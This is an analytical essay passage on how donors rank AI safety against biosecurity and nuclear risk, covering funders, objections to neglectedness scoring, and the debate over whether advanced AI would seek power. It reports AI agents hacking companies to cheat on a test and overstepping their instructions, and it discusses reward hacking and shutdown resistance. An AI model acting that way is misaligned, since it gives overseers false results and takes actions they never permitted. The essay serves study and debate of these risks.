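Coefficient Giving has put AI first by a wide margin. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI safety received roughly two-fifths of the total. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start new AI safety projects, partly because the field has "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Berger also told Semafor that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

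Biosecurity is another priority for Coefficient Giving, partly because of AI. In a 2026 call for proposals, it argued that AI could make it easier for people to develop new biological weapons. According to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), the British government also put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million in credits and access to their models.

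80,000 Hours focuses on the same two fields, AI and biosecurity. It discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so we shouldn't count their agreement as two independent judgements.

Other funders spread their money differently. Founders Pledge, whose programme on global catastrophic risks received $10.8 million in 2025, pays for unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability and new technologies. It also helped start the joint nuclear fund because, it says, most promising nuclear projects need more money than a single funder can provide. This is another threshold, and another reason to doubt that the first few dollars always reduce risk the most. Carnegie Corporation, the largest remaining donor to nuclear security, has given more than $160 million over four decades. One of its programme officers justified the latest grants by saying that new technologies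 are complicating nuclear dangers and making conflict more likely. Funders in all three fields now cite AI as a reason to give.

Donors who put AI safety first may still be reluctant to pay for slowing AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement behind much of this funding has grown too close to AI companies. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that several major AI safety donors have much of their wealth in AI. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A successful campaign to slow AI could therefore reduce the wealth of the donors who funded it. This doesn't show that the donors have ranked the problems wrongly, but it is a reason to expect that slowing will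 stay underfunded compared with research.

### Objections to the framework

It is easy to count a small budget twice when scoring fields for neglectedness and tractability. Suppose one field has a tenth of another's budget. A donor scores it ten times higher for neglectedness, then ten times higher again for tractability because "a little money would go a long way there". Both scores reflect the same small budget, so the field looks 100 times better when it should look ten times better. Strictly defined, tractability measures the effect of a proportional increase in funding, which prevents the double counting, but people who score problems by feel often forget this definition.

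The formula also fails when nobody is working on a problem. With *S* at zero, the first dollar is an infinite proportional increase and so appears infinitely valuable. Mirror life was close to this situation before scientists warned about it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* suggests skipping neglectedness and asking directly what share of the problem a dollar solves, if each dollar achieves the same amount however much others have spent, as when hauling away a pile of rubbish. For mirror life in 2023, that would have meant estimating the cost of getting the relevant scientists to discuss the danger.

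Another criticism is that the framework ranks whole fields, while donors choose between particular projects. The best nuclear project may be better than a typical AI project even if AI is the better field. Defenders reply that the framework is for deciding where to look, and that someone must then examine the actual proposals. AI safety grantmaking seems to fit that reply. 80,000 Hours says grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, though they sometimes use rough calculations for smaller questions.

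The framework also leaves out personal fit. A dollar is equally useful whoever gives it, but a former arms negotiator might achieve twenty times as much in nuclear diplomacy as in AI research, a larger difference than most of those in the tables. The usual fix is to multiply the result by a fourth factor for fit. 80,000 Hours does something like this informally when it recommends grantmaking only to people who are well suited to it. Hazell, who now argues that more people should consider grantmaking, took the job partly because it was the only one in AI safety available at the time.

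## Why do informed people disagree about putting AI first?

People who have studied these dangers for years still disagree about what to do first. Some would slow AI. Others think AI is the greatest danger but would rather make it safe than delay it. Some would deal with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change first, because we know how they cause harm. Others think nobody can rank all these dangers in a single order.

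### Slow AI first

People who would slow AI first argue that it poses the largest risk and that the harm would be the hardest to undo. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, but people who lost control of a superintelligence might never regain it, so nobody could learn from the first failure.

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project turned this view into a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China would make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of in the next few years, and people would spend the extra time solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

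Some people who build AI are just as worried. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Smith also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%. AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and they may overrate how powerful their own field will become. But many would lose money or status in a slowdown, so self-interest doesn't easily explain their answers.

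### Make AI safe without a long delay

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks slowing down would probably be good if people could do it well. But he points out in *Import AI 458* (2026) that no coordinated global slowdown exists, and that companies and countries are competing at great speed.

Slowing only the more careful company could raise the total risk, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a launch by a careful company carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a launch by a careless one carries 20%, and the careless company has a 20% chance of launching first. The total risk is 12%. If only the careful company slowed down, its risk might fall to 9%, but the careless company's chance of launching first might rise to 50%. The total risk would then be 14.5%. If both slowed down and each cut its risk by one percentage point, while the odds of who launches first stayed the same, the total would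 fall to 11%.

People who accept this argument usually want more safety research, or a short pause late in development, as Bostrom suggests. They can also ask what a longer pause is for. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticizes Anthropic for calling for a slowdown without saying what would end it. A fixed date such as 2040 doesn't fully answer this, because the work done during the pause might be finished earlier or still be incomplete by then.

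Dario Amodei moved towards slowing AI in September 2026. Smith reports that over the previous few months, Amodei had become convinced that investing in risk prevention wasn't enough and that companies also had to slow their progress. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked companies to cheat on a test, and the possibility that AI could soon improve itself without human help. Both are reasons to think AI is more dangerous, but they don't make a slowdown easier to arrange. A slowdown may have become easier to arrange, though, because Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, quickly agreed with him.

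The statement "Pacing the Frontier" is a possible compromise. It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, and people can support building those tools without agreeing on when to use them. According to Clark, people from most of the major Western AI companies signed it, including the chief executive of Anthropic.

### Deal with known dangers first

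Thousands of nuclear warheads exist, pandemics have killed millions, and scientists can measure how fast the climate is warming. An AI takeover would require a series of events that nobody has seen. A donor who cares about results might therefore prefer to fund work on a danger that is certainly real and has familiar remedies.

The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave this view some support by ranking nuclear weapons above AI as a potential cause of global catastrophe. But they ranked AI first for extinction, so their forecasts support putting nuclear weapons first only for people who care about very large disasters roughly as much as about extinction.

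People make this argument surprisingly rarely when they discuss AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They first posted the study in December 2025, and the revised version covers 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into chains of reasoning, and a third combined their work. Each chain leads from premises to a conclusion, and each premise is a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about causes or a value judgement. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

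The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk. Only five speakers, in five chains, claimed that other catastrophic threats outweigh AI. Twelve speakers, in 14 chains, said that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate or severely harm humanity. Five speakers, in six chains, said that advanced AI would help solve dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. One guest ranked biology above AI, arguing that an AI that wiped us out might go on to do something interesting with the universe, while a pathogen would leave nothing behind.

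These counts don't show how common each view is among experts. The guests aren't a representative sample, and the models kept only the guests' statements about AI. A nuclear strategist who never mentioned AI wouldn't appear in the results.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists to find their root disagreements, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement. On existential risk, about 40% of these disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable.

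But deciding what to do first is a different question from whether AI might kill everyone. Two people who both think extinction is unacceptable may disagree about how much worse it is than a war that kills a billion people, or about how many deaths from disease they would accept to prevent extinction. So 11% is probably too low an estimate of how much values matter to the ranking.

### Would an advanced AI seek power?

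The case for putting other dangers first is stronger if advanced AI is unlikely to seek power. Many people expect it to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, money and power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that instrumental convergence is true only in a form too weak to justify the fear of power-seeking AI. Power would help many agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

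People who expect AI to care less about such things point to mistakes in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

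That answer is weak evidence, because a model can describe good behaviour and then behave badly. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) says the agents in the Hugging Face attack went after targets that their instructions had ruled out. Hacking companies to cheat on a test is far less serious than taking over the world, but it shows that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

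Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with three possible outcomes, or let people shut it down, which has only one. If we shuffle the values the agent places on the seven outcomes, shutdown ranks highest only one time in seven, so most agents produced this way would resist it.

Thorstad objects that nobody chooses an AI's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Arguing from such counts also gives odd results. If designers replaced shutdown with a hundred harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same argument would predict that most agents want to count sheep.

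Thorstad points out that if he is right, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. How much the ranking changes depends on how much of AI's danger comes from power-seeking. As a made-up example, suppose power-seeking accounts for seven of the ten percentage points of risk that Ord gave AI, and Thorstad's criticism persuades us to cut those seven by nine-tenths. AI's risk would then fall to 3.7%, barely above Ord's 3.3% for engineered pathogens. AI could still help people start wars or make weapons.

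The best reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Tarsney (2025). He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that in several senses an agent with unknown goals will tend to prefer more of it.

He also proves that this tendency can't always predict what an agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50% and leaves each of the others at one in six. An agent that fears a single outcome prefers the first option, while one that wants a single outcome prefers the second. We can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing its goals.

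This problem largely disappears if an AI could gain nearly absolute power, because it could then have whatever it wanted most. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. The AI should try to gain power once its chance of success exceeds 20% if its present situation is worth 0.2, but only once the chance exceeds 90% if its situation is worth 0.9. An AI is therefore less likely to try if it is content with its position or faces many strong rivals.

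Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's point about training still stands. But Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad shows that nobody has proved power-seeking likely, but the case for putting AI first requires only that its probability isn't very small.

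### Don't rank them at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to ranking these dangers by probability. They made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither.

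Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if more research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is speculative in this sense. They say the risk of nuclear war isn't, because its uncertainty comes mostly from events that haven't happened yet.

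This distinction doesn't put nuclear war first, because forecasts of nuclear war also lack a good record of similar events. A risk that may be zero can still be a good reason to wait. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is safe and a 50% chance that it carries a 10% risk, launching it carries a 5% risk overall. If two years of research would show which is true, waiting could avoid nearly all of that risk. At Ord's rates, the delay would add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk from other dangers.

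Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to forcing companies to wait, because they think governments shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also doubt that people would trust a badly misaligned system with anything important. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, people would shut it down and redesign it long before that point.

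"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose effects took time to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. It recommends that governments invest in resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. On this view, bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and controls on dangerous materials work whether an attacker uses AI or the internet, so there is little point in asking whether AI or pathogens should come first.

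Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some tradeoffs remain. Making powerful AI widely available helps defenders and stops a few companies from controlling it, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They recommend expanding access cautiously and being ready to change course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* is a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. The two sides agreed about jobs, but Thompson thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. The reply argues that restrictions would gain at most a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. It also points out that the U.S. government once restricted encryption software,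 which later made online banking possible.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that an attacker, unlike a company, can use a new AI capability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits and that people can control it without aligning it. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 makes strict limits on how fast its abilities can improve look less plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast a hospital or bank can reorganise around AI.

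### Virologists and AI companies

In September 2026, Amodei's warning about scientists using Claude for virus research annoyed several virologists. The medical historian Mark Honigsbaum compared it with earlier fears about gain-of-function experiments. He takes the danger seriously but thinks people may exaggerate it, since turning a design into a weapon still requires an advanced laboratory and people willing to work there. He also reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen worries that an AI company can decide by itself which research is too dangerous and shut it down.

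Another virologist used the comparison to criticize the AI companies. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retells their recent security incidents as a series of virus leaks. In this version, a virus escapes from one laboratory and infects a competitor. The laboratory admits the leak only when the competitor is about to report it. More leaks follow around the world, while the laboratories continue to regulate themselves. Rasmussen says real virologists have to follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

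The satire makes a good case for outside oversight of AI companies, but it exaggerates the contrast with pathogen research. American rules on that research rely heavily on scientists' honesty, and the U.S. government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. An escaped virus can also multiply without help, whereas developers can usually stop an AI agent that runs on their own computers.

Rasmussen doesn't rank AI above pathogens. In a post that Honigsbaum quotes, she calls AI bioweapons "imaginary" and accuses AI companies of using them to distract from the safety of their own products. Virologists have a stake in this debate, because some have already lost funding over fears of engineered viruses. But her argument shows that people can support strict rules for AI laboratories, which would probably slow some of their work, without believing that AI might cause extinction.

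### Assumptions that would change the ranking

Each of these views depends on assumptions that could be wrong. The table shows what supporters of each view should do differently if one of its assumptions is false.

| View | Assumption | Kind | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI first | Researchers would use the extra years to make AI much safer | Fact | Put other dangers first, unless AI can be stopped for good |
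| Slow AI first | The United States and China would make a deal and keep it | Political feasibility | Put safety research first |
| Make AI safe without a long delay | Rivals would continue if careful developers stopped | Political feasibility | Slow AI first |
| Make AI safe without a long delay (Bostrom's version) | The interests of people alive today should decide the timing | Values | Wait longer in most cases |
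| Deal with known dangers first | An AI takeover is very unlikely | Fact | Put AI first |
| Deal with known dangers first | A disaster that humanity survives matters nearly as much as extinction | Values | Put AI first, even on the superforecasters' estimates |
| Don't rank them at all | Ordinary defences would also work against a highly capable AI acting on its own | Fact | Put preventing or slowing such an AI first |
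| Don't rank them at all | Governments need reasons that most people can accept before they restrict a technology | Values | Use rough estimates to decide what to restrict first |
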